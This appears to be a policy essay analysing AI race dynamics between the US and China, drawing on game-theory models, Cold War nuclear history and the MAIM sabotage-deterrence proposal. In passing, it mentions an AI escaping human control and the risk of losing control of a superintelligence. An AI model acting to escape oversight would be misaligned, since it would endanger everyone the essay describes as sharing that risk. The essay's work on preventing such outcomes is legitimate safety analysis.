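|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
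| 0.2 | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Two equal countries may keep racing even though both would prefer a joint pause, because neither wants to be the only one to stop. A lead removes the need for trust between them. With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does once *C* is above 1.4, and the follower also pauses once *C* is above 3.6.

Between those two values, the leader pauses alone, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62% and the risk of disaster from 15% to about 6%. A leader that fears disaster enough accepts that trade. The follower races because it has a chance of overtaking the leader and is less likely to win by being careful.

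In this model, a country that "pauses" can still be the first to build superintelligence, so a pause is closer to careful development than to a halt. The countries also choose only once, so the leader cannot change its decision when it sees the follower catching up. Two of the paper's seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

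*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about evenly matched rivals. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of being safe, deploying it lowers a side's payoff by 1, and a disaster lowers both sides' payoffs by 10. If the AI is safe, whoever deploys first gets 8 and the other side gets nothing.

- Deploying first yields 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −2 on average.
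- Letting the rival deploy yields −0.5 × 10 = −5.

Each side deploys despite expecting a loss, because it expects to lose more by waiting. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". Making the disaster worse doesn't change the choice, since it lowers the payoffs from deploying and waiting by the same amount. A large enough prize for second place removes the incentive to deploy first. If the second side gets 40% of the prize of 8, deploying first yields −3.6 and waiting yields −3.4.

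This argument assumes that if one side holds back, the other deploys an equally dangerous system at once. That assumption doesn't hold when one side has a clear lead. In Tan's model, safety research halves the risk over some fixed period. If that period is six months, a leader with a year to spare can reduce the risk from 50% to 12.5% before its rival can deploy anything. With the same payoffs, waiting a year has an expected value of 0.875 × 8 − 0.125 × 10 − 1 = 4.75, compared with −2 for deploying immediately. The size of the disaster affects the leader's decision again, because waiting changes the chance of it.

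Tan also describes a reason for the leader not to wait. A developer that thinks its rival is less careful will see deploying first as a way to prevent a disaster, and the worse the disaster would be, the stronger this reason becomes. An American company could make this argument about China or about an American competitor.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are more hopeful than Tan about evenly matched countries. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, they found that cooperation becomes more stable once both countries think the risks of haste outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, because the countries in their model choose before the race starts, while those in his are already racing. Neither model gives one country a lead, so we can't use them to determine what a lead would change.

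### More than two racers

Most of these models have two players, but the United States has several companies near the frontier. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when all teams know each other's capabilities, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because somebody is more likely to be close behind the leader. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 67% to 83%.

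*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reports a similar result from a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

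If full precautions took a year, then under the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, an American developer seven weeks ahead of its nearest domestic competitor would take all of them only if its enmity towards that competitor were 0.13 or less. Enmity may well be lower between American companies than between Washington and Beijing, but billions of dollars depend on which company is ahead.

Stafford and colleagues also tried their model with three racers. At intermediate levels of enmity, two tied leaders and one follower could be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader with two followers. This somewhat resembles a race between two American companies and a Chinese one, although enmity in the model is the same between every pair of racers.

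### Which assumptions fit AI?

The models disagree largely because they describe different contests.

| Model | What does the loser get? | How can the follower overtake? | Who suffers a disaster? | Effect of a large lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | More if enmity is low | By taking more risk | Everyone | The leader is careful |
| Stafford and colleagues | More if enmity is low | By learning faster or taking more risk | Everyone | The follower gambles or waits |
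| Fudenberg and colleagues | Nothing | Only by leapfrogging | No disaster in the model | The follower quits |
| Harris and Vickers | Less than the winner | By luck and effort | No disaster in the model | Both ease off |
| Roussel and colleagues | Depends on the winner's advantage | By luck or taking more risk | Everyone | The leader may pause alone |
| Tan | Close to nothing | Neither side is ahead | Everyone | Not in the model |

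These models all have a finish line, but AI development may not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a clear goal, which is why "there is no GDP race". They take the goal to be AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate everyone else, but doubt that finishing first would bring that dominance. If they are right, losing isn't permanent, so a follower has less reason to gamble or give up.

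Second place in AI is worth something at present. Chinese companies sell models that are months behind the frontier, so a patent race in which the loser gets nothing is a poor description of the current market. But governments act on what they expect. If Beijing thinks an American superintelligence would leave China at Washington's mercy, it will behave as if second place were worthless, whatever Chinese companies earn today.

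Leapfrogging describes competition among American companies much better than competition between the US and China. American developers often overtake one another for the lead, while China has stayed months behind. The follower in Fudenberg and colleagues' model would have quit long ago in China's position, but China has kept going, probably because it can benefit without being first.

The two countries share only some of the risks from AI. An AI that escaped human control would threaten both, and so might a weapon that criminals built with the help of AI. But an AI that gives bad medical advice mostly harms its own users and developer. Models that assume a shared disaster therefore apply more to the most dangerous systems than to everyday carelessness.

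Progress is visible only after a release, so the leader's safety level in *Racing to the Precipice* depends on how far ahead it thinks it is. If full precautions take a year and enmity is 1, a leader that is seven months ahead can choose a safety level of 0.58, but it will choose 0.17 if it thinks it is only two months ahead.

Harris and Vickers's contest probably fits the United States and China today best, since the follower keeps trying, overtaking is hard but possible, and neither side expects the next AI model to decide the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* would become more relevant if both governments believed that a decisive system was near.

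None of the formal models in the table allows for the follower learning from the leader, though distillation alone may be worth about half of the American compute advantage. If a leader's new AI models help its rival, the leader widens its lead less by working harder than Harris and Vickers's result suggests. It would also lose less of its lead by slowing down than the formal models imply, because the follower would have less to copy.

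## Have clear leads and races coexisted before?

Formal models predict several outcomes when one side is well ahead, so historical cases are useful. The closest precedent began in 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union was racing to catch up, and no agreement limited either side.

### Four years with the only bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The lead was just over 49 months, about four times the one-year threshold for a clear lead.

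Soviet physicists had worked on a bomb during the war, but it became the country's top priority only after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, the Soviet State Defense Committee created a Special Committee to run the project. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites a historian's estimate that the Soviet project cost more than the American one.

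The Soviet Union was far behind mainly because it began its full effort after the Americans had finished. The Americans took about three years and nine months from the beginning of the Manhattan Project to their first test, and the Soviet crash programme took four years. China's AI companies are already working hard while American companies are still advancing the frontier, so this source of a long lead is missing today.

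Espionage shortened the American lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed its secrets to Moscow. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, estimates that intelligence-gathering saved the Soviets a year or two. By that estimate, the lead would have been five or six years without spying, which removed between a fifth and a third of it.

The US government also made some information public in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. But *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) gives much of the credit for the bomb to the Soviet Union's own outstanding research in nuclear physics before the war.

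The lead ended sooner than most officials in Washington expected. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, disagreed because he thought the Soviet Union lacked precision industry and good uranium. The United States was secretly trying to buy up the world's supply of high-grade uranium. One early war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

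In July 1948, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, though it considered mid-1950 possible. According to Burr, its analysts repeated the 1953 estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test. They expected the US monopoly to last about eight years, but it lasted about four.

Its lead seems to have made the United States ease off more than the Soviet Union. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 at the end of 1948, although demobilisation and production problems also kept the number down. After the Soviet test, US officials wrote a report, NSC 68, calling for a huge increase in military spending, and the government pressed ahead with the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret partly to avoid provoking this reaction. In Harris and Vickers's models of a race, both sides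 ease off as the gap grows, but here only the Americans did.

The United States also kept an advantage after it lost its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. By then the United States had many hundreds.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States did offer to give up its monopoly. In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear facility. Countries could keep control of peaceful research and power stations. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the group that worked out the details.

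Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the UN in June, made it much tougher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its nuclear resources at the start, while the Americans would keep their bombs until the final stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process without losing much.

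The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied a few days later with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and keep the veto. Each side was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that this was enough to defeat the plan because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as "a dead letter by early 1947". Both countries had kept building bombs throughout the talks.

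A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes was enough to make it fail. Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for American bombs.

The American lead made an agreement less attractive to both sides. Many officials in Washington expected to stay ahead for years, so they had little reason to give up what some called "the winning weapon". Moscow would have had to accept inferiority while the Americans decided whether to complete the deal. The monopoly also didn't give Washington much leverage. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, became more willing to cooperate in late 1945 after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets.

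### Why the United States did not attack

Some influential people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured force. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, thought the United States should threaten war.

In December 1947, a military board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. According to Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), the Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the paragraphs containing this recommendation for President Truman's attention and did not try to discredit them. But preventive war never became official policy, and in 1950 the Air Force removed the commandant of its Air War College for recommending it in public. Gentile attributes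 this partly to the American ideal of never striking first.

An attack would also have been very difficult. The United States had few bombs and did not know where many of its targets were. Planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Europe in response. A military study in May 1949 found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry and might strengthen the population's will to fight. The historian David Holloway notes that the Joint Chiefs then based an emergency war plan on the assumption that such attacks would not defeat the Soviet Union.

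American officials' mistaken belief that their lead was secure may have helped to keep the peace. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that officials who expected a long monopoly saw no urgent need to attack, and that good intelligence about Soviet progress could have triggered a war. Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when it was too late to save the monopoly.

### From one month to five years

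A four-year lead was unusually long. Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a table of technology races, showing when various countries acquired bombs, satellites, missiles and other important technologies. The table here compares the first two countries for several of them, with more exact dates and alternative definitions where the definition changes the result.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
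|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, any design | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, two-stage design | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 months |
| Intercontinental missile, first long-range test | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
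| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |
| Multiple-warhead missile, deployed | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Three of the six lags are longer than a year under the loosest definition of each technology, and four are under the stricter definitions. Both clear leads and narrow margins were therefore common during the Cold War. Six races between the same two countries are too few to give a useful average, however, and Bostrom chose technologies that governments cared about, which tends to select cases where the second country was trying hard.

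The hydrogen bomb shows how much the definition of a lead can matter. The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, like an ordinary atomic bomb, and its designers could not scale it up very far. They did not achieve the two-stage design, which can be made almost arbitrarily powerful, until 1955. But an aircraft could carry the 1953 device, while the American device of 1952 was the size of a small building. The Soviet Union was hardly behind if the lead is measured by usable weapons.

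The order of the countries can even change depending on the milestone. The Soviet Union was the first to test an intercontinental missile, but the United States put one into service slightly earlier.

A short lag could provoke as strong a reaction as a long one. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, four months before the first American one, but the launch persuaded many Americans that they were losing a much larger contest, and they came to fear a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10–25 intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had. The Kennedy administration still built up to about a thousand of its own. The United States was racing while ahead, at first because it thought it was behind and later with much less justification.

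### Did a lead bring the other side to the table?

Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped that an American lead in AI would let Washington negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. The Baruch Plan is evidence against this, and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) are often cited as evidence that rivals reach agreements when neither is ahead.

President Johnson proposed talks on limiting missiles in 1967, when the United States had about twice as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. The talks began in November 1969, when the numbers were roughly equal. Moscow was in no hurry to accept limits while it was behind, but Washington also caused some of the delay by postponing the talks after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

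In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their intercontinental missile launchers at about 1,600 Soviet and 1,054 American. The United States kept more bombers and warheads, so the two sides were roughly balanced overall. Zaidi and Dafoe think a bargain in 1946 would also have been easier if the two sides had been equal in conventional and nuclear strength.

The United States had a clear lead in multiple-warhead missiles and kept them out of SALT I to protect it. The Soviet Union ended that lead within about three years by deploying its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads. Both sides became less secure, because one missile could now destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gave each side more reason to fire first. Henry Kissinger, who had helped to negotiate SALT I, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

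The other half of SALT I, which covered missile defences, fits Aschenbrenner's hope better. The Soviet premier had rejected limits on these defences in 1967. After Congress narrowly approved an American system in 1969, Moscow became much keener on limits, probably because it feared that American technology would be superior. The 1972 treaty restricted each country to two defensive sites.

An advantage also brought concessions in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union and much stronger forces near Cuba. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, but in return the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Being behind made the Soviet Union back down, and probably also made it race harder afterwards. It then built missiles until it reached parity.

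The best example of an agreement that preserved a lead is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. The Americans could easily have outbuilt Japan, so Japan had something to gain from a limit. It also got an American and British promise not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

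A lead can therefore get a rival to negotiate when the rival expects to fall further behind without a deal. It is less useful when the rival expects to catch up, as Stalin did in 1946. No leader in these cases gave up a clear lead it already had to get an agreement.

Agreements also did not stop either country from wanting to be ahead. Njolstad's *In Search of Superiority* (1994) describes American policy across the Cold War as "a continuous search for superiority". ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, a campaign group's case for international AI rules, acknowledges that the SALT treaties did little to reduce arsenals, but credits them with preparing the way for later treaties that did.

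### How far the comparison with AI holds

Many historians are wary of using the past like this. In *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, Gavin (2019) writes that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, and that their work disappoints policymakers who want direct lessons. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) is more hopeful that the experience of the scientists who built the bomb can help people developing AI and other transformative technologies.

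Zaidi and Dafoe take a position between these. They point out that the early nuclear period is a single case that one large shock could have changed, so they put less weight on how it ended than on how the people involved formed beliefs and made decisions. On that approach, the bad estimates of 1948 are more instructive than the 49-month figure. Washington misjudged its lead by years even though it had only one rival to watch and a fairly clear idea of what it was trying to build.

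The main objection to an arms-race comparison is that there may be no such race in AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that AI development has neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They warn that American talk of a race could create one. Their findings are a good reason not to assume that Beijing resembles Stalin's government. But a race needs only one side to hurry out of fear, as the Americans did when they worried about a German bomb.

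AI is also much easier to copy, so a lead in it should be harder to keep than the nuclear monopoly was. Spying removed at most about a third of the American nuclear lead, while the Institute for Progress thinks that distillation removes about half of the lead that American compute should provide. Distillation requires only access to a product on public sale, whereas Soviet spies had to find sources inside secret laboratories.

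It is also harder to tell when a rival in AI has caught up. An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust within days of the Soviet test, and within three weeks the government was confident that the dust came from an atomic bomb. No similar event would reveal that a Chinese laboratory had matched the best American model. SALT I relied on satellites to count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting".

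AI capability grows continuously, so a developer can match last year's model and still be a year behind. A country either has an atomic bomb or doesn't, and the US lead ended when the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The hydrogen bomb is a better guide to AI in this respect, because there was a dispute over what counted as one.

Continuous growth also makes parity less stable. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and still destroy its attacker, extra bombs add little, so it can accept a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which more AI capability would stop being useful. If there is none, two equal powers might still be afraid to stop, and SALT I would be a poor guide to the effects of parity in AI.

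The American nuclear program was a single government project, so Truman could let bomb production lag without another American laboratory taking the lead. If the leading American AI company slowed down today, it could lose its lead to another American company.

AI developers also have customers. Atomic bombs earned nothing, so a government saved money by building fewer, whereas a company that delays an AI model loses revenue that would have paid for its next chips. But a follower that earns money from second place might be less desperate than the Soviet Union was in 1945, when second place meant having no bomb.

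During the Cold War, the United States also helped its rival in a way that did not depend on the two being equally strong. It shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries could share methods of making AI safe in the same way, because nobody gains if a rival loses control of its AI. But a leader might be more reluctant to share these methods, because making an AI model follow instructions more reliably could also make it more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

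## What would the country behind do about a widening lead?

Stalin answered the American nuclear monopoly with a crash programme that he was unwilling to trade away. Beijing might respond to a growing American lead in AI the same way, or it might barely respond. Much depends on what Chinese leaders think the lead would let the United States do to them.

### Is China racing now?

Some evidence suggests that China wants to be first. A 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Chinese companies have also collected over 150 million answers from Claude, which they would be unlikely to do if they were content to lag.

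China's official policy emphasizes using AI more than inventing it. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-enabled devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan sets no such target for matching the best American models.

Kahl argues in Foreign Affairs that the United States and China are heading for different kinds of AI leadership. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, so the United States will probably keep the best models. China could still lead in spreading slightly weaker but cheaper AI around the world and in building it into factories, vehicles and robots. Kahl calls this outcome "asymmetric" bipolarity. A country with that strategy has less to fear from a one-year lead, because year-old models can still do a lot in a factory.

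Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and benefit from policies that help them move faster. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with past cases in which groups with a stake in the matter exaggerated foreign threats. They add that even the American government seems to be racing inconsistently, since it has repeatedly loosened chip controls.

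China's spending fits their view. Alibaba's planned annual investment in AI is only about a ninth of the average that four large American companies planned to spend in 2026. Beijing also limits how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies use, which would be an odd choice if it expected superintelligence in two years and thought second place meant subjugation.

This evidence is inconclusive. Chinese companies have less money and fewer chips, so low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, and a secret programme would leave few public signs. Most likely, Beijing is not racing to superintelligence, but several Chinese companies are racing to avoid falling behind American ones. This still counts as a race in the sense used here, but it gives China much less reason to do anything desperate.

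### Accepting second place or trying harder

The country behind can reasonably accept second place if it can survive being second. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI improves armies gradually, other countries can keep up by developing their own systems and spreading them through their economies. China also has a nuclear deterrent. Some people worry that advanced AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, but the political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do so.

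If Chinese leaders agree with Fearon, they can protect themselves without catching up, by making their missiles and computer networks harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient instead of entering an all-out race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience probably makes more sense for the follower than for the leader, because the follower has more reason to doubt that it would win a race.

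Speeding up makes sense for the country behind if second place looks dangerous and more effort could change the result. China's fastest way to do this would be to pool its companies' chips in a national project. Pooling is more attractive when China is six months behind than when it is 18 months behind, because a single project might close a six-month gap before American AI becomes decisive. Beijing would therefore do best to start early, but it may not have the evidence that would persuade it to make this sacrifice until later.

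Taking less care is rational mainly for a follower that would lose by being careful but might win by being reckless, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Recklessness also helps only if it saves enough time, and a Chinese company that is short of chips may gain only a few weeks by skipping its safety tests.

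### Theft and economic pressure

Theft is rational for the follower in almost any version of the contest, since it takes few resources and the thief can deny it. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader, whose rivals will keep pace if their spies can get in and may turn to force if they can't. Any measure that lengthens the lead by stopping theft or distillation also removes one of the follower's peaceful ways of catching up. The leader still has good reasons to protect its models, including from criminals, but it should expect the follower to look for other options.

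China could also use its control over critical minerals. In October 2025, it announced much tighter export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and some chipmaking equipment. After President Trump met President Xi at the end of that month, China suspended the new controls for a year. A threat like this is rational when the follower expects a quick concession and would lose less than the leader from a long dispute. The threat gets weaker with use, because buyers start paying for mines and refineries elsewhere.

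A mineral embargo would do little to close a lead directly, because it doesn't affect chips that are already running. Disrupting chip production would do more. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think a powerful state could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. But China probably gets most of its compute from foreign-made chips too. If neither side could get new ones, the ratio of their compute would stay about the same, so the lead might stop growing but would not shrink much. That would appeal mainly to a follower that expected to fall further behind.

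### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A follower that can't catch up might try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks and colleagues built a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI. They named the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It works as follows:

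1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and no promise of good behaviour would reassure them.
2. Its rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to giving it such control.
3. Each country knows that its own project is open to sabotage, so it avoids making a bid for dominance.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney includes strikes on the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs.

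Countries have sabotaged one another's weapons programmes before. The Allies attacked Germany's nuclear programme during the Second World War, and the United States later launched cyberattacks on the programmes of Iran (with Israel) and North Korea. But each target was either already at war with the attacker or far weaker. Neither would be true if China sabotaged an American project.

MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore dismiss the objection that a victim might not know who sabotaged it. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could never identify the saboteur.

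#### Can rivals see what is happening?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing progress reliably is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Timing is a related problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the scheme requires a stage before superintelligence when outsiders can detect progress and interrupt it. Its author, David Abecassis, worries that AI could go from automating research to superintelligence within days or weeks.

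Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this transition takes months to years. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that it is therefore unfair to blame MAIM for that danger.

The second reply is only half convincing. Bad intelligence would be dangerous even without MAIM, but it is a bigger problem for a theory that relies on well-timed threats than for most others. Because AI companies often hold back their best models, a follower that watched only public releases could easily act too late, and one that knew about this delay might act too early.

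#### Where is the red line?

Wildeford and Delaney object in "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work" that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while MAIM has nothing as clear. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that "Superintelligence Strategy" does draw a line at fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. They also think vague lines can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no country seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

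A company could technically stay short of the line Hendrycks and Khoja propose, fully autonomous AI research, by leaving a few people in charge of a process that AI runs almost entirely. It could then truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous. A vague line might still deter the leader from going close to it, but the follower would be unsure when to act, and the two sides may place the line differently. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to talk continually about what they would not tolerate, which would help if the governments were honest with each other.

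#### Could the leader protect its data centres?

Hendrycks and Khoja think that hardening would be too slow and expensive to save a project in the near term. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the money and time spent on protection would come out of research. They also advise countries against drastic hardening, because rivals would see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

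Those are good reasons to think complete protection is unlikely. But partial protection could be worse than none. If the leader could block cyberattacks but not missiles, the follower would lose its least dangerous means of sabotage and keep the most dangerous. A longer lead might have the same effect. Government hackers don't depend entirely on AI models, but defenders a year ahead in AI would probably stop more of their attacks.

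#### Would sabotage deter anyone?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes perhaps the most serious objection. A country loses its superintelligence project whether it gives in to a threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and is sabotaged, so it has little to lose by continuing the project.

Suppose that winning is worth *V*, sabotage stops the project with probability *m*, and the failed racer suffers an additional penalty *P*. Compared with giving up, racing pays if

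(1 − *m*) × *V* > *m* × *P*

Without an additional penalty, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works 80% of the time, the penalty must be at least a quarter of the prize's value to deter racing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful against a determined racer. Rivals would start with mild interference and increase it, and the racer would have to spend heavily on protection even if no attack came. If the racer continued anyway, it would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response. In the formula, these effects increase *P*. But a larger penalty looks more like war and gives the leader more reason to retaliate.

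Rehman and colleagues also warn that a country could attack too soon on poor intelligence, and call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the bid for dominance is the real coercion and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes. That may happen, but a leading country whose data centres have been sabotaged is unlikely to accept that the attack was self-defence.

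In the single-round version of a model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would get the most economic growth from cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. The possibility of decisive new weapons or a pre-emptive strike makes the contest less stable. The model is consistent with both sides of this dispute, since it supports the prediction that rivals would turn to sabotage but gives little reason to expect calm.

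### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman address Americans who want a government project to reach superintelligence before China. These Americans assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that racing would then be self-defeating.

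If Beijing understands that an American superintelligence could cancel out its nuclear deterrent, it has reason to attack before the project is finished. It might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman think that the United States could avoid a serious risk of this in only three circumstances:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the main reason for an American race disappears.
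- The United States hides its progress. But the project would use so much electricity, equipment and staff that China would probably notice.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the United States has no spare time for safety.

The third circumstance matters most for a clear lead. On this argument, a lead long enough to give the leader time for caution is also long enough to end the follower's hope of winning, and that hope was its reason not to attack.

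Avoiding war would still leave the problem of controlling the AI. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, because rivals would see slow progress coming and could respond. But very fast progress leaves little time to check whether a system is safe. If the project did remain under control, the few people running it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, which might make a coup much easier.

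Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, in which a country wants to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. The case for racing usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The table compares the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's example with those that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the case for racing, use to represent it. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters much.

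| What happens | Payoff in the trust dilemma | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 10 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 2 | 4 |
| Both countries race | 1 | 2 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

Whether a country should hold back depends mainly on whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint. If winning alone is worth 2 and mutual restraint is worth 10, the country should hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, it should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

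Trust matters even when a government takes the danger seriously. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally terrible, so it builds. It would hold back only if it believed the chance of China building one was below 10%.

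A supporter of racing could first reply that Beijing would probably not attack a nuclear power over what looks like a commercial activity. Rendall and colleagues find such a war hard to imagine, partly because officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. But they also think that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

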